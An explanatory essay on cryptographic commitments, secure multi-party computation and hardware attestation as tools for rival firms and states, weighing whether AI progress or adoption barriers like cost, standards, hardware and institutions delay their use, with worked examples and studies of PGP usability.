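# Whether AI Capability or Adoption, Hardware and Institutions Hold Back Coordination Tools

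## The three tools and how they help rivals cooperate

A coordination tool is a technology that helps parties with conflicting interests reach, keep or check an agreement. The three tools in dispute come from cryptography and chip design. Cryptographic commitments let a party lock in a value without revealing it. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their data to each other. Hardware attestation lets a party check remotely what software a machine is running.

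All three tools address the same problem. Two parties would both gain from an agreement, but neither can tell whether the other is keeping it without seeing things the other has good reason to hide. For example, two companies that develop AI systems might each agree not to train a model above a certain size before it has passed some safety tests, if they could be sure the other would do the same. To be sure, each would have to read the other's training records, which show how its rival builds models, and that is what they compete on. Revealing those records may hurt the companies more than the agreement would help them, so the deal can fail even though both want it.

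The same thing happens in ordinary commerce. A UN handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023) describes a statistics office that wants product prices from many retailers to calculate economic statistics. The retailers are reluctant to share them because a competitor who obtained the prices in bulk could use them against the retailers.

The usual remedy is an outsider whom everybody trusts, such as a notary, an auditor or an inspectorate. The outsider might hold sealed offers until a deadline, add up figures that nobody else may see, or watch in person what happens inside a building. But rivals often cannot find an outsider whom both sides accept and who can be relied on to keep secrets, refuse bribes and guard against burglary. Each of the tools takes over one of the outsider's jobs.

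### Sealed bids without an envelope

A cryptographic commitment is a published code that fixes a value now and lets its owner reveal it later, when others can check that it matches the code. Suppose a town takes bids to build a bridge, and a firm wants to offer 4.2 million euros. If the firm submits its bid early, an official might leak it to a competitor. If it waits until the last minute, competitors may suspect that someone leaked their bids to it. The firm wants to fix its bid today and reveal it only once all the other bids are fixed.

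A hash function makes this possible. It is a public procedure that turns text or a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Anyone can run it, and the same input always gives the same output. Changing one character of the input gives an output that looks unrelated to the first. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output, or to find two inputs with the same output.

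The firm picks a long random number *r*, writes it in front of its bid *b*, and computes the hash of the two together:

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *b*)

Here H is the hash function and the double bar means "followed by". The firm publishes *c*. After the deadline it publishes *r* and *b*, and anyone can run the hash function on them and check whether the result is *c*.

The random number keeps the bid hidden. Without it, a competitor who expects a bid in whole thousands of euros, below ten million, has only about 10,000 figures to try. A laptop can hash them all in a moment, and the one that gives *c* is the bid. With a 128-bit random number, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 strings to try for each possible bid, which is too many to search. The hash function keeps the bid fixed. If the firm sees its competitors' offers and wants to change its bid to 4,000,000, it needs another number *r*′ for which H(*r*′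 ‖ 4,000,000) equals the *c* it has already published, and it has no practical way to find one.

These guarantees cannot both hold against unlimited computing power. If only one bid fits the code *c*, an opponent with that power could try every combination until one produced *c*, and would then know the bid. If several bids fit, the opponent could not tell which one the firm made, but a firm with the same power could find another bid that fits and reveal that one instead. Designers therefore choose which guarantee should hold against any amount of computing power, and rely on the other being infeasible to break in practice.

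A party can also commit to a long list with a single code and later reveal one entry without showing the rest. A company could commit to a year of training logs this way. An inspector would then pick a week at random, and the company would reveal that week's logs. If someone changed a page after the company shared the code, that page would not match it. The code does not show that the logs were accurate when the company wrote them. It also cannot force anyone to reveal what they committed to. A bidder who regrets its offer can stay silent, so the town needs a rule for that case, such as a deposit that silent bidders lose.

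Opening a commitment reveals the whole value, which is often more than the other side needs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data. For example, a woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend, and she wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. He takes the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. The UN handbook lists three properties required of such a proof. An honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier (completeness), a prover with a false statement does not (soundness), and the verifier learns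 nothing confidential beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). Working systems use algebra instead of balls, and in many of them the prover sends one file that the verifier checks alone. The bridge-building firm could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden bid is under the town's budget ceiling without revealing the bid.

### An average of three secret figures

When several parties want a result that depends on all their private inputs, they can use secure multi-party computation (MPC), a protocol that lets them compute the result and learn nothing else. MPC commonly relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into parts that look random on their own but give back the number when combined.

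For example, three firms, A, B and C, want to know their average spending on security. Their figures, in the same unit, are 40, 50 and 60. They agree to count as on a clock, but starting over at 1,000 instead of 12, so 1,040 becomes 40. The limit only has to be larger than any total they could reach. Each firm splits its figure into three parts, drawing two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to the figure. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each firm then adds up the parts it holds and publishes the subtotal.

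| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum, counting round at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 712 | 155 | 173 | 40 |
| B's figure | 308 | 690 | 52 | 50 |
| C's figure | 421 | 87 | 552 | 60 |
| Published subtotal | 441 | 932 | 777 | 150 |

The subtotals add up to 2,150, which counts as 150, and a third of that is 50. The method works because the subtotals together include each of the nine parts exactly once, and the order of addition does not matter.

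Firm A has now seen one part of B's figure, the 308, but can't infer anything about the figure from it. If B's figure had been 900, B could have drawn the same 308 and made the other two parts add up to 592, and the same is true of every figure from 0 to 999. A learns the total of 150 from the subtotals and can subtract its own 40, so it knows that B and C spend 110 between them, but not how much each spends.

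If A and B pool what they know, they can work out the total from the average, subtract their own figures and find that C spends 60. They could do the same if an honest accountant collected the figures in private and announced the average, so the protocol is not at fault. With only two firms, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. The UN handbook therefore separates input privacy, which means that those who do the computing cannot see the inputs, from output privacy, which depends on how much the published result reveals. MPC provides input privacy, but the parties must decide for themselves which results are safe to publish.

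Cryptographers count a protocol as secure if cheating participants can do no more harm in it than they could if everyone gave their figures to the imaginary accountant, who is incorruptible and sends back the answer. This is a demanding test, but a protocol can pass it and still accept false figures, because participants could lie to the accountant too. If C enters 90 instead of 60, the average comes out at 60 and nobody notices. To prevent this, the firms need something from outside the calculation, such as figures that an auditor has signed beforehand.

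The toy version also gives the last firm to publish an advantage it would not have with the accountant. Suppose A and B have published 441 and 932 and C has not yet published anything. C can add its own 777 and learn the average before anyone else. It can then publish nothing, or publish 877 instead and push the total to 250. Cryptographic commitments fix part of this. If each firm first publishes a commitment to its subtotal, and the firms open them only once all three are out, C can no longer choose its subtotal after seeing the others. It can still commit to a wrong number blindly or refuse to open its commitment. Modern protocols built to withstand cheating add zero-knowledge proofs. According to the UN handbook, honest players use these to detect bad behaviour and typically remove the player responsible.

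The guarantees a protocol can offer depend on how many participants cheat. According to the UN handbook, a protocol can keep inputs private and produce a correct result even when most participants break the rules. It can also guarantee that either everyone gets the result or nobody does, but only when a majority follows the rules. If only two rivals take part and one cheats, there is no honest majority. The cheater cannot read the other's input, but in general it may be able to get the result and prevent the other side from getting it.

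The simplest kind of secret sharing splits a number into parts, all of which are needed to recover it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that needs only some of the parts. Draw a straight line on graph paper that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, say at 40, and give each person a different point on the line. With a slope of 7, the points are (1, 47), (2, 54) and (3, 61). Any two people can draw the line and read off 40, but one person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any value. Real schemes wrap around to zero at a prime number, much as the firms did at 1,000, so that the size of a point gives no hint of the secret. Curves that bend more need more points, so the parties can choose how many of them must agree to recover the secret. If they choose fewer than the whole group, they can still recover it after losing one member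 or one member's records.

Averages are an easy case, because each firm can add the parts it holds without communicating with the others. Multiplication requires an extra exchange of messages. These messages are a large part of the overhead, meaning the extra time, computation or money that protection requires. Addition and multiplication can be combined to perform any calculation a computer can do, and cryptographers proved in the 1980s that parties can in principle compute any function this way.

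### A signed report from a distant chip

MPC protects the numbers the parties choose to enter, but it cannot show what a rival's computers are doing in the meantime, which is what many agreements are about. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about what it is and what software it runs, and a distant party can check that statement. Attestation is usually used with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *RA-WEBs* (2024), a paper on attestation for web services, defines such an environment by two functions: it isolates a program from all other software on the machine, including the operating system, and it gives a remote party strong assurance that the expected program is running inside. The data inside are not encrypted while the chip works on them, as the UN handbook points out,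 so the hardware protects them by blocking outside access.

Suppose firm A wants to analyse firm B's customer records on a machine in A's own building. B agrees on the condition that only one program, which both firms have read, accesses the records.

The process starts at the factory, where the maker gives each chip a secret signing key. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The maker certifies that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied how this works on the H100, a processor that AI companies use to train and run models. Based on NVIDIA's patents, they report that the company burns a unique, unchangeable identity key into the silicon during manufacture, and that a single security processor on the chip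 can read it. The chip signs its reports with another key derived from identities of this kind.

When A's machine starts up, it measures its software by computing a hash, the same operation that sealed the bid for the bridge. Changing one line of a program therefore gives a different string. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) is an architecture for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which produces many of the internet's technical standards. It describes how measurements build on one another. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system. That program measures the core of the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for an application. Each layer is recorded before it runs, and the design has to prevent it from changing its own entry afterwards.

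B now sends the machine a nonce, a random number that B has not used before. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it. Without the nonce, A could run the agreed program once, save the report, and send B a copy every month while the machine did something else. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's report covers the device's identity, measurements of its built-in software, and its current security settings.

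When the report arrives, B checks that the signature leads back to a key the maker has certified, that the nonce is its own, and that the measurements match the hash of the program both firms read. If all three checks pass, B sends the key that unlocks its records over a private channel that ends inside the protected environment. A has had the encrypted records on its disks all along but cannot read them without the key.

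B need not do all the checking itself. Birkholz and colleagues call whoever judges the report the "verifier", and the party that acts on the verdict the "relying party". One organisation may fill both roles. If the roles are separate, the machine can get a verdict from a verifier and show it to relying parties, or the relying party can forward the machine's report to a verifier. *SoK* (2025), a review of protected virtual machines in public clouds, describes how the verifier applies its own rules to the report and the relying party then applies different rules to the verdict. A separate verifier makes attestation possible for a small firm, or a government without chip experts, but they must then trust the verifier as well.

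B has to trust a lot, starting with the maker of the chip, who must have kept no copies of the secret keys and certified no fakes. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge the evidence if they compromise the process that puts the keys into the chips. This risk may be tolerable between two companies in one country, but it looks worse between two states, since one of them may well have jurisdiction over the maker.

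B also relies on whoever supplies the known-good measurements, because a hash is useful only if someone vouches for the program it was computed from. B has read the agreed program and can compute that hash itself, but it can't check the chip's built-in software as easily. Gu and colleagues could inspect the source code of only one component of NVIDIA's system, so a customer has to trust the company about the rest. If an outside verifier judges the report, B must trust that verifier too, and NVIDIA itself offers such a service for its own chips. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points to an alternative called Veraison, an open-source verifier whose code anyone can read. The paper also stresses keeping the verifier separate from both the machine being checked and the party that acts on the result.

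The machine is on A's premises, and A has a motive to tamper with it. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a checker may trust devices on its own premises and refuse those that others own. Rivals face this problem because each wants assurance about hardware that the other holds. The H100 is designed to protect against an owner who listens in on the connection between the processor and the rest of the computer, but not against one who opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside. Gu and colleagues explain that its threat model treats the second attack as highly impractical. That may be a fair judgement about a cloud company and its customers, but a state that suspects another of cheating on a treaty would have reason to ask for stronger protection.

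Even a report that passes every check doesn't rule out cheating. The approved program may contain a flaw that lets A read the records anyway. A may also have a second machine that it never mentioned and that sends no report. Attestation can show B only what one chip is running at about the time of the signature, so an agreement that limits everything a rival does needs a separate way to count the rival's chips.

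### Two meanings of "commitment"

A cryptographic commitment fixes a value, but "commitment" has a second meaning in the study of bargaining. A party makes a credible commitment about its future conduct when the other side can see that it has made breaking its word impossible, or worse for itself than keeping it. An army that burns the bridge behind it has credibly committed not to retreat, and a company that signs a contract with a heavy penalty for late delivery has credibly committed to deliver on time.

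Suppose an AI developer writes "we will train no model above this size before June", publishes a hash of that sentence combined with a random number, and reveals both in June. Everyone can then verify that the developer wrote the sentence months ago and has not changed it. But the hash doesn't show whether the developer kept to the limit, or create any incentive to do so. Printing the sentence in a newspaper would have proved the same things and put the developer's reputation at stake from the first day.

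The tools can still help make promises credible, because a penalty deters only if someone can establish the breach. A bidder that loses a deposit unless it opens its bid has a reason to open it, and the published code settles any dispute over what the bid was. A rival that receives a new attestation report every hour can notice within the hour that the agreed software has stopped, and can then stop keeping its own side of the bargain. In both cases, the deposit or the threat of retaliation gives the other party a reason to keep its promise, and the tool provides the evidence needed to act on a breach. Parties that have no penalty to impose, or would not dare to impose one, gain much less from that evidence.

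The disputed claim is that tools like these are little used because of their cost, missing standards, unsuitable hardware and slow institutions, and that funding deployment therefore matters more than the order in which AI capabilities arrive. The opposing view is that the most useful versions need better AI than exists today, which would make that order very important.

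## What it means to call something the bottleneck

To call cost, hardware or slow institutions the bottleneck is to make a claim about dates. It means that rivals would start using a coordination tool sooner if that obstacle shrank, and hardly any sooner if AI improved faster. The argument for this has five premises, and the fifth doubles as the conclusion:

1. The core functions of the tools work without better AI.
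2. Parties rarely use the tools where they would help rivals cooperate.
3. Cost, missing standards, unsuitable hardware and slow institutions explain why.
4. AI progress will not remove these obstacles in the time that matters.
5. Changing the order in which AI capabilities arrive therefore moves the date of use little, and deployment investment moves it more.

No single author defends the whole argument in this form. It combines claims from different people, some of whom would reject the rest. Premise 1 is close to a working assumption of ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2025), the plan for a programme on secure dealings between AI agents, treats coordination as separable from intelligence and expects progress even with "stupid" agents. The plan also gives some support to premises 2 and 3. According to ARIA, sharing data privately requires custom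 legal agreements and specialist cryptographic tools, which a large pharmaceutical company can manage but a small clinic can't.

Premise 4 draws on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which warns that testing and implementing verification mechanisms takes substantial time. The paper urges an early start, especially on mechanisms that need "serial time" because their steps must be done in order. Premise 4 adds a forecast that AI will not shorten this work much.

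Premise 5 is the most disputed. The research organisation Forethought holds that even small speed-ups of helpful applications could be crucial, because they could change whether a protective capability or a dangerous one comes first. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* counts removing non-AI barriers to adoption among the ways to speed them up. But Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* expects near-term AI to make coordination itself much easier, which is also a reason to doubt premise 1.

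Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion because they expect AI to draft the missing standards and help design the missing chips. Premise 5 also assumes that money can shorten the slow steps. If a committee takes two years because its members don't trust each other, a larger budget may not speed it up.

### The counterfactual test

A bottleneck is the constraint that, if relaxed alone, would bring a tool into use soonest. We can find it by estimating when use will begin, then estimating the date again with each constraint relaxed in turn while the others stay the same.

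Which constraint counts as the bottleneck depends on how much each one is relaxed, so comparing them requires a common measure. One could compare the effects of shortening each step by six months, or of spending ten million pounds on each. The two measures can identify different bottlenecks because some steps are more expensive to shorten than others, and an investor needs the one based on spending.

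Project planners work out such dates with the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. They list every step, how long it takes and which steps must come before it. A builder can't put the roof on before the walls are up, but can order the kitchen while the walls are going up. If the walls and roof take eight months and the kitchen takes three to arrive, a faster kitchen supplier won't get the house finished any earlier. The kitchen has five months of slack, so the builder can order it up to five months after work starts without delaying the house.

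Something can be necessary without being the bottleneck. Attestation is useless without a network connection to carry the report, but data centres already have one, and a better connection would not bring treaty verification any closer. Similarly, a tool may need an AI component to work, but getting that component sooner may not help. A slow step is not necessarily the bottleneck either, since it can take years without delaying anything if something else happening at the same time takes longer.

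A lack of demand is a different problem. If two governments each expect to win a race, neither wants a limit on racing, and they would not use even a perfect verification system. The test detects this, since no cheaper protocol or better chip changes the date. But demand can itself depend on the tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists political will among the things still to be built, and also argues that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has in the past. A lack of requests for a verification tool is therefore ambiguous, because governments may have no interest in the deal or may have given up on it because they saw no way to check it.

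For AI treaties, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that developers first build and pilot the verification mechanisms, then expert attackers try to break them, and only then do manufacturers produce them for wide adoption. This order is meant to make good use of the attackers' and manufacturers' limited time, so it is partly a choice. A government in a hurry could start production while the attackers were still at work, at the risk of having to scrap the chips.

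The first of these steps had barely begun when *Verifying International Agreements on AI* appeared. The report says most of the specific problems it lists were getting little or no work in early 2025, because they concern an unusual situation in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all collude against the verifier. The exceptions it found included $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of chip safeguards, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

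### An invented timetable

The following figures are invented to show how the test works. Two countries want to check that neither trains an AI system above an agreed size. They need secure hardware that records what their chips do, and an AI component that searches the records for signs of cheating. Work on both starts today. The AI component is ready at month 12 and the hardware at month 36. Once both are ready, testing and official approval take 24 months.

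Approval can't start until both parts are ready, so use begins at month 36 + 24 = 60. Suppose also that a danger the agreement was meant to prevent arrives at month 50.

| Change | AI ready | Hardware ready | Approval takes | Use begins | Compared with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 36 | 24 months | 60 | 10 months late |
| AI component six months earlier | 6 | 36 | 24 months | 60 | 10 months late |
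| Hardware six months earlier | 12 | 30 | 24 months | 54 | 4 months late |
| AI halves the approval work | 12 | 36 | 12 months | 48 | 2 months early |

The AI component will be ready two years before the hardware, so getting it sooner achieves nothing, and it could arrive two years late without delaying anyone. Defenders of the argument have this situation in mind.

The last two rows shorten the path by different amounts, one by six months and the other by twelve, so they can't be compared directly. Cutting twelve months from the hardware would also bring use forward to month 48. Hardware and approval are therefore joint bottlenecks in this timetable, and an investor should spend on whichever is cheaper to shorten.

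Speeding up the hardware can save only 24 of its 36 months, though. Even if the chips were ready today, use would not begin until month 36, because the AI component would not be ready until month 12. Once those 24 months are saved, the AI component becomes the bottleneck. A claim about what holds a tool back therefore applies only to one timetable, and it can stop being true once people act on it.

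The value of getting the tool into use sooner depends on how the danger at month 50 does its damage. Hardware that comes six months earlier shortens the unprotected period from ten months to four, which may be valuable if the danger grows slowly. If a single event does all the damage at month 50, only a gain of ten months or more helps. Delaying the danger by a year would also put the tool in place in time, without changing the tool's date. The order in which capabilities arrive can therefore matter even if premise 5 is right about when use begins.

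There is some reason to expect dangers to come before protections. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link of a chain can do great harm. The two countries need hardware, software and approval, while an attacker may need only one vulnerability. This is a general economic argument, so we can't use it to predict the month when any particular danger will arrive.

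In the last row, AI brings the tool into use a year earlier, even though the AI component was never the bottleneck, because AI does part of the approval work. Premise 4 has to rule out this kind of help, so it isn't enough to show that the tool itself needs no better AI.

### How far a faster step can help

Computer designers met the same problem in the 1960s, when some proposed building faster machines by linking many processors. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, objected that part of every job has to be done in sequence. He estimated that about 40 per cent of instructions went on managing data, and thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even if everything else were done in parallel, the remaining overhead would limit the gain in speed to five to seven times. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential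 speed rose by nearly as much.

His paper contained no equations, but later writers turned the point into a formula, now called Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

*S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *s* becomes. In the timetable above, approval takes 24 of the 60 months on the critical path, so *f* is 0.4. Halving the approval time gives 1/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25, and 60 divided by 1.25 is 48, as in the table. Instant approval would still leave 36 months. The AI component is not on the critical path, so for small changes its *f* is zero and speeding it up saves no time.

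*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI in chip design. If writing a design takes 20 per cent of a project and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1.235. Even infinitely fast writing would raise that only to 1.25. The 20 per cent is an illustrative assumption. The paper also warns that real workflows are not serial, and that the accelerated fraction changes if AI also helps with specification, debugging or checking. A critic of premise 4 can therefore accept the formula and dispute the size of *f*.

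That dispute depends on what fills the 24 months of approval. Suppose staff spend six months writing tests and analysing results, and eighteen on field trials and negotiation. AI that does the writing and analysis 20 times faster cuts approval to 18.3 months, and use begins a little after month 54, still too late for the danger at month 50. For use to begin by then, approval can take at most 14 months, so AI would have to save at least ten. That requires shortening the trials or negotiation as well as the writing and analysis.

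*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers a reason to doubt that AI could remove so much. In its model of AI-assisted work, people must think through whatever is new in a task, and this can't be sped up, even by adding more AI agents. Approving the first treaty verification system would involve much that is new. But the paper's simulations work out the consequences of its assumptions without testing them, so its support for premise 4 depends on whether people must do the novel part.

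The paper also raises a counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law, that extra capacity can be used to do more work in the same time. An approval office with AI assistants might review ten tools a year instead of one, without spending less time on each. That would help a tool waiting in the queue, but not one already under review.

### When every part has to work

The critical path shows when a tool could come into use, but not whether it will then work. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models products that a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. In the model, each task has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, which can be read as the chance that someone does it properly. The expected value of the product is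 proportional to these qualities multiplied together.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a verification tool has a 0.9 chance of adequate AI, a 0.9 chance of secure hardware and a 0.2 chance of acceptance by both governments. The chance that all three conditions are met is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 16.2 per cent. Perfect AI would raise this overall chance to 18 per cent. Raising the chance of acceptance by the same 0.1, to 0.3, would instead raise the overall chance to 24.3 per cent.

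Whether this favours investing in deployment depends on how improvement is measured. Improving any of the three parts by a tenth of its present value raises the product by a tenth. The weakest part is the best one to improve only if raising each part by the same number of percentage points takes about the same investment, and winning over a hostile government may take far more than fixing a program.

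Kremer also showed that improving one task is worth more when the other tasks are done well. If acceptance stood at 0.8, perfect AI would add 7.2 percentage points to the chance of success, four times as much as before. Better AI and better institutions therefore make each other more valuable, which makes it harder to argue that funders should rank them. Kremer assumed, however, that mistakes in different tasks are independent. That assumption fails when governments refuse a tool because nobody has proved its chips secure, since better hardware then also raises acceptance.

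Gans and Goldfarb (2026) later applied the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. They found that automating one task changes the return to automating others, and that firms may have to adopt several changes together even while the technology improves smoothly. Rivals might likewise adopt no part of a verification system until the chips, rules and software are all good enough, then adopt all of it within a year. If adoption works like this, Premise 2 is weaker evidence, because a long period without use would not show that the improvements made during it had no value.

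### Where premise 4 is exposed

Some of the people who supply premise 1 expect AI to remove the obstacles named in premise 3. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) suggests that AI could make security cheaper and simpler by writing security protocols on demand. *Scaling Trust* gives the example of agents that set up a private exchange of health data in seconds rather than days, without the custom legal and cryptographic work this now takes. These are goals of a funding programme, and ARIA still lists agents' ability to devise new protocols as an open question.

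Meeting the goals would matter more for some tools than for others. A small clinic that can't afford a cryptographer might start using secure computation as soon as an AI system could do the work of one. The two countries in the timetable would save a few days on writing a protocol, which is very little compared with 60 months. They would also need someone to check the AI system's newly invented protocol, which could lengthen the approval.

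History gives some reason to watch which steps AI takes over, rather than how much it improves at the steps it already does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimated that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, American business would have lost about 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. The paper is preliminary, and it relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks had been automated and when, so the exact figure is uncertain. In the timetable, a program that ran the approval tests would take over a new task, while a better program for searching chip records would improve a task that machines already do.

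How much such a program saved would depend on the steps before and after it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) modelled work as a series of dependent steps and found that the gains from AI depend on whether the steps it can do are next to each other. AI could design the tests, run them and write up the results without interruption if officials signed off once at the end, but not if they had to sign off after every test. In the model, the returns to better AI can also fall for a while before they rise, so a few years in which AI made no difference to approval times would be weak evidence about later years.

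Some of the waiting doesn't depend on labour. If both governments insist on watching the hardware run for twelve months before they rely on it, the trial takes twelve months however good the AI is. AI could shorten the trial only by helping to convince them that simulations or shorter tests are enough, and rivals who distrust each other's chips may also distrust each other's simulations.

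## Why security tools that work can go unused for years

Premise 3 says that coordination tools are rare because of cost, missing standards, unsuitable hardware and slow institutions. Older security tools can help test this, because researchers have had years to measure who uses them. Working software existed for encrypted email, encrypted web traffic and post-quantum cryptography while most of the intended users went without it, and none of these tools needed better AI.

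### Six barriers to adoption

| Barrier | What stops the user | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | The price of licences, equipment and extra computing | A lower price or a subsidy |
| Integration work | The labour of fitting the tool into existing systems and learning to use it | Simpler software, automation or hired experts |
| Missing standards | Products from different makers don't work together, or buyers can't tell which version is safe | An agreed specification, with tests for it |
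| Unclear law and liability | Nobody knows whether the law permits or requires the tool, or who pays if it fails | A statute, a court ruling or a contract |
| Distrust of the supplier | The maker or operator could abuse its position | Open code, outside inspection or another supplier |
| Network threshold | The tool is worth little until others use it | Enough users joining at about the same time |

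All six barriers leave a tool unused, so they are easy to confuse from outside. The counterfactual test helps to tell them apart. For example, if people would still ignore a free version, price isn't holding the tool back.

Several barriers can hold back a security tool at once. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, studied DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's directory of names so that an attacker can't secretly send visitors to a false address. Signatures could double or triple the bandwidth that the companies running the directory had to pay for. Signing all 40 million names then registered under .com would probably have taken more memory than the servers had, so engineers were changing the standard to let operators sign only some of the names.

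Cheaper memory would not have settled another debate among experts, over who should hold the key at the top of the system, on which every other signature depends. Other governments had a reason to care about the outcome because ICANN managed the top of the directory under a memorandum with the US Department of Commerce.

### The network threshold

DNSSEC also offered little benefit to early adopters. A site gains little from signing its entry until visitors' software checks signatures, and visitors gain little from checking until sites sign. Ozment and Schechter capture this in a simple model of a network of *N* users. Adopting the tool costs user *i* a fixed amount *c*ᵢ and brings a benefit *b*ᵢ(*A*), where *A* is the set of users who have adopted it. The benefit never falls when someone else adopts it.

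To simplify, suppose that all users have the same cost and the same benefit, and that the benefit depends only on the share of users who have adopted, *x* = |*A*|/*N*. A user then joins as soon as

*B*(*x*) > *c*

The critical mass is the share at which *B*(*x*) equals *c*. Below it, nobody joins by choice, even when everyone would gain if all joined. Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem. Above the critical mass, each new user makes the tool more attractive to the rest, and adoption continues without help.

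The critical mass depends on how the benefit grows. Let *M* be the benefit to each user once everyone has joined. One rule, named after the engineer Robert Metcalfe, values every possible connection equally, which gives a straight line:

*B*(*x*) = *M*(*Nx* − 1)/(*N* − 1)

Odlyzko and Tilly argued that later connections add less than early ones. Their version gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens:

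*B*(*x*) = ln(1 + (e^*M* − 1)*x*)

In an invented example, a tool would be worth 5,000 euros to each of 1,000 firms if all of them used it, so *M* is 5 in thousands of euros. The table shows how many firms must already have joined before the next one gains by joining.

| Cost to each firm | Straight line | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 400 | 43 |
| 1,000 euros | 200 | 11 |

The critical mass can be 40 per cent of firms or about 4 per cent, even with the same cost and the same final benefit. Any estimate of a new tool's critical mass therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how the tool's value grows. The figures from the curve illustrate only its shape, because they also change if we count in single euros instead of thousands, which is a weakness of the formula.

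If each firm's benefit rises in a straight line as more firms join, a funder could get past the threshold by paying each early firm the gap between its cost and its benefit on the day it joins. The first firm would need the full 2,000 euros and the 400th almost nothing, for a total of about 400,000 euros. The other 600 firms would then join without a subsidy. Together, the 1,000 firms would end up 3 million euros better off, not counting the subsidy, so investing in deployment can be well worth the money in such a case.

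A subsidy is one of six remedies that Ozment and Schechter list. A government can require everyone to adopt the tool, or only enough users to reach the critical mass. Designers can bundle the tool with something that helps even a lone user, or make it useful within one organisation, as fax machines were for companies that first bought them to connect their own offices. Groups of users can also agree to adopt it together.

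Agreement should be easiest when only two parties are involved. On the straight line with *N* = 2, one user alone gets no benefit and two get the full benefit, so two rivals who sign an agreement to use a tool pass the threshold at once. The threshold therefore does not explain well why two governments lack a tool that only they would use. It is more relevant to things they would share with others, such as attestation features that chip makers will build only for a large market.

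Not all economists accept that thresholds cause much delay. Ozment and Schechter report that in an earlier model by Farrell and Saloner, identical, fully informed firms always switch to a better standard, and delay comes from incomplete information. If that is right, firms may need only a reliable way to learn one another's intentions.

Tools that prove where something came from have an extra difficulty. Suppose Bob's email program checks signatures, and he receives an unsigned message with Alice's name on it. The message is a forgery if Alice signs everything, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signatures, and Bob often can't tell which. Accepting unsigned messages would make his checks nearly useless, while rejecting them would cut him off from everyone who doesn't sign. Ozment and Schechter count this loss of contact as a drawback of adoption, and it is largest when few others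 have adopted.

*Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018) links the poor record of optional security protocols to uncertain incentives and the base-rate fallacy. When few people sign their messages, nearly all unsigned messages are innocent, so almost every alarm about a missing signature is false. A verifier that refused to deal with any machine that sent no attestation report would have the same problem. If few machines sent reports, most of those it refused would be innocent.

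### Encrypted email

PGP is a program for encrypting and signing email. Each user has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which decrypts those messages. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) chose to test PGP 5.0 because its interface looked well designed by the standards of ordinary software.

Twelve experienced email users took part in the study, none of whom could describe the difference between public-key and older cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send five colleagues a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted. This meant creating a pair of keys, publishing the public one, fetching the colleagues' public keys and encrypting the message with them. A researcher answered emails in the colleagues' names and prompted participants who had made mistakes.

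Only four of the twelve managed it. Three sent the secret unencrypted by accident, and one of them seemed to believe the program had encrypted it. Eleven worked out how to encrypt, but seven of them used only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read the result. Another generated new keys for his colleagues and encrypted the message with those.

The test also included a small problem with incompatible standards. One colleague had an older type of key, and his software couldn't read a message encrypted for the whole group. Two of the four successful participants found a way to reach him.

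Whitten and Tygar designed their test to find severe problems, and a laboratory test of twelve people can't show how often email users in general would fail. But researchers at Brigham Young University later got a similar result with Mailvelope, a newer PGP program. According to SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study*, they tested 20 people in ten pairs, and only one pair managed to communicate securely.

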